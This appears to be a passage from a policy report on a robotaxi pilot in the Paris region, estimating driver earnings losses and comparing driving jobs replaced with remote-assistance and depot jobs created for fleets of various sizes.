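*Uber supprime 3 300 emplois face aux robotaxis* (Tessier, 2026) links the loss of 3,300 jobs at Uber, 10% of its workforce, to the rise of robotaxis. This is weak evidence of how robotaxis affect jobs, because the figure covers Uber's own employees and excludes its drivers, and a company can cut office staff for many reasons.

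Self-employed drivers would probably lose income through longer waits between trips, which dismissal figures would not show. Suppose a driver takes in €18 an hour and pays €6 for the car, insurance and other fixed costs, leaving €12. If robotaxis take a tenth of the trips and no driver leaves, the driver takes in €16.20 and keeps €10.20, or 15% less. If some drivers leave or fewer new ones join, those who remain recover part of the loss. Lower fares could also attract more passengers, but this would help drivers only if the platforms gave them some of the extra trips.

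To measure the effect on drivers properly, a researcher would need their earnings per hour logged in, including waiting time, in cities with and without robotaxis. Total earnings could stay stable only because drivers were working longer. The platforms hold these records and could share them with the Métropole's evaluator before the cars arrive.

### Jobs in the pilot and in a large fleet

The table compares the work that driverless cars could replace with the new jobs they would need. The figures are again based on 12 hours of service a day and two trips an hour. A full-time job is 1,607 hours a year, the French legal standard. For illustration, each remote assistant is assumed to look after ten cars in the pilot and 30 in the larger fleets, and every ten cars to need one seven-hour depot shift a day.

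| | Pilot of 33 | Fleet of 1,500 | Fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips a day | 792 | 36,000 | 240,000 |
| Full-time driving jobs needed for the same hours | 90 | 4,100 | 27,300 |
| Remote assistance jobs | 11 | 140 | 910 |
| Depot jobs | 6 | 240 | 1,600 |

The pilot would have almost no effect on drivers across the region. Even if each of its trips would otherwise have gone to a taxi or VTC, it would replace the work of about 90 of the region's tens of thousands of drivers. It would also create about 90 jobs for safety operators while they were still required on board, roughly offsetting the loss. A few drivers who depend on late trips from one station could still notice a difference.

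A fleet of 10,000 could do the work of 27,300 full-time drivers and create about 2,500 jobs, or one for every 11 drivers it replaced. Having one assistant for every ten cars would add about 1,800 jobs, still far too few to make up for the loss. No one has proposed a fleet of that size for Greater Paris, and under the current EU limit no single vehicle type could supply it quickly. But a profitable ride-hailing business might need a fleet on that scale.

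The new jobs would not automatically go to former drivers. A depot cleaner has to work near the cars, but a remote assistant could work in another region or country if the authorities allowed it. Some drivers would welcome a salary, sick pay and regular hours. Others chose driving because they could set their own schedule, and an eight-hour shift in front of a screen would suit them poorly.

How fast the fleet grows matters as much to drivers as how large it becomes. If 50,000 people drove for a living in the region, and a tenth of them left the trade each year, that would be 5,000 departures a year. A fleet that grew to 10,000 vehicles over ten years would replace about 2,700 driving jobs a year, so most of the adjustment could come from recruiting fewer new drivers. If the fleet reached that size in three years, it would replace about 9,100 jobs a year, and many drivers would lose work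 while still paying for their car or licence.

Driverless cars could also run services for which no drivers are available. *Robotaxis* expects them to help public transport most in regions with a shortage of drivers. Automating a night service that no operator can staff would not take away any driver's job. This argument is convincing for the quiet trips the partners describe, but much less so for a busy afternoon at La Défense, where VTC drivers are already waiting for requests.
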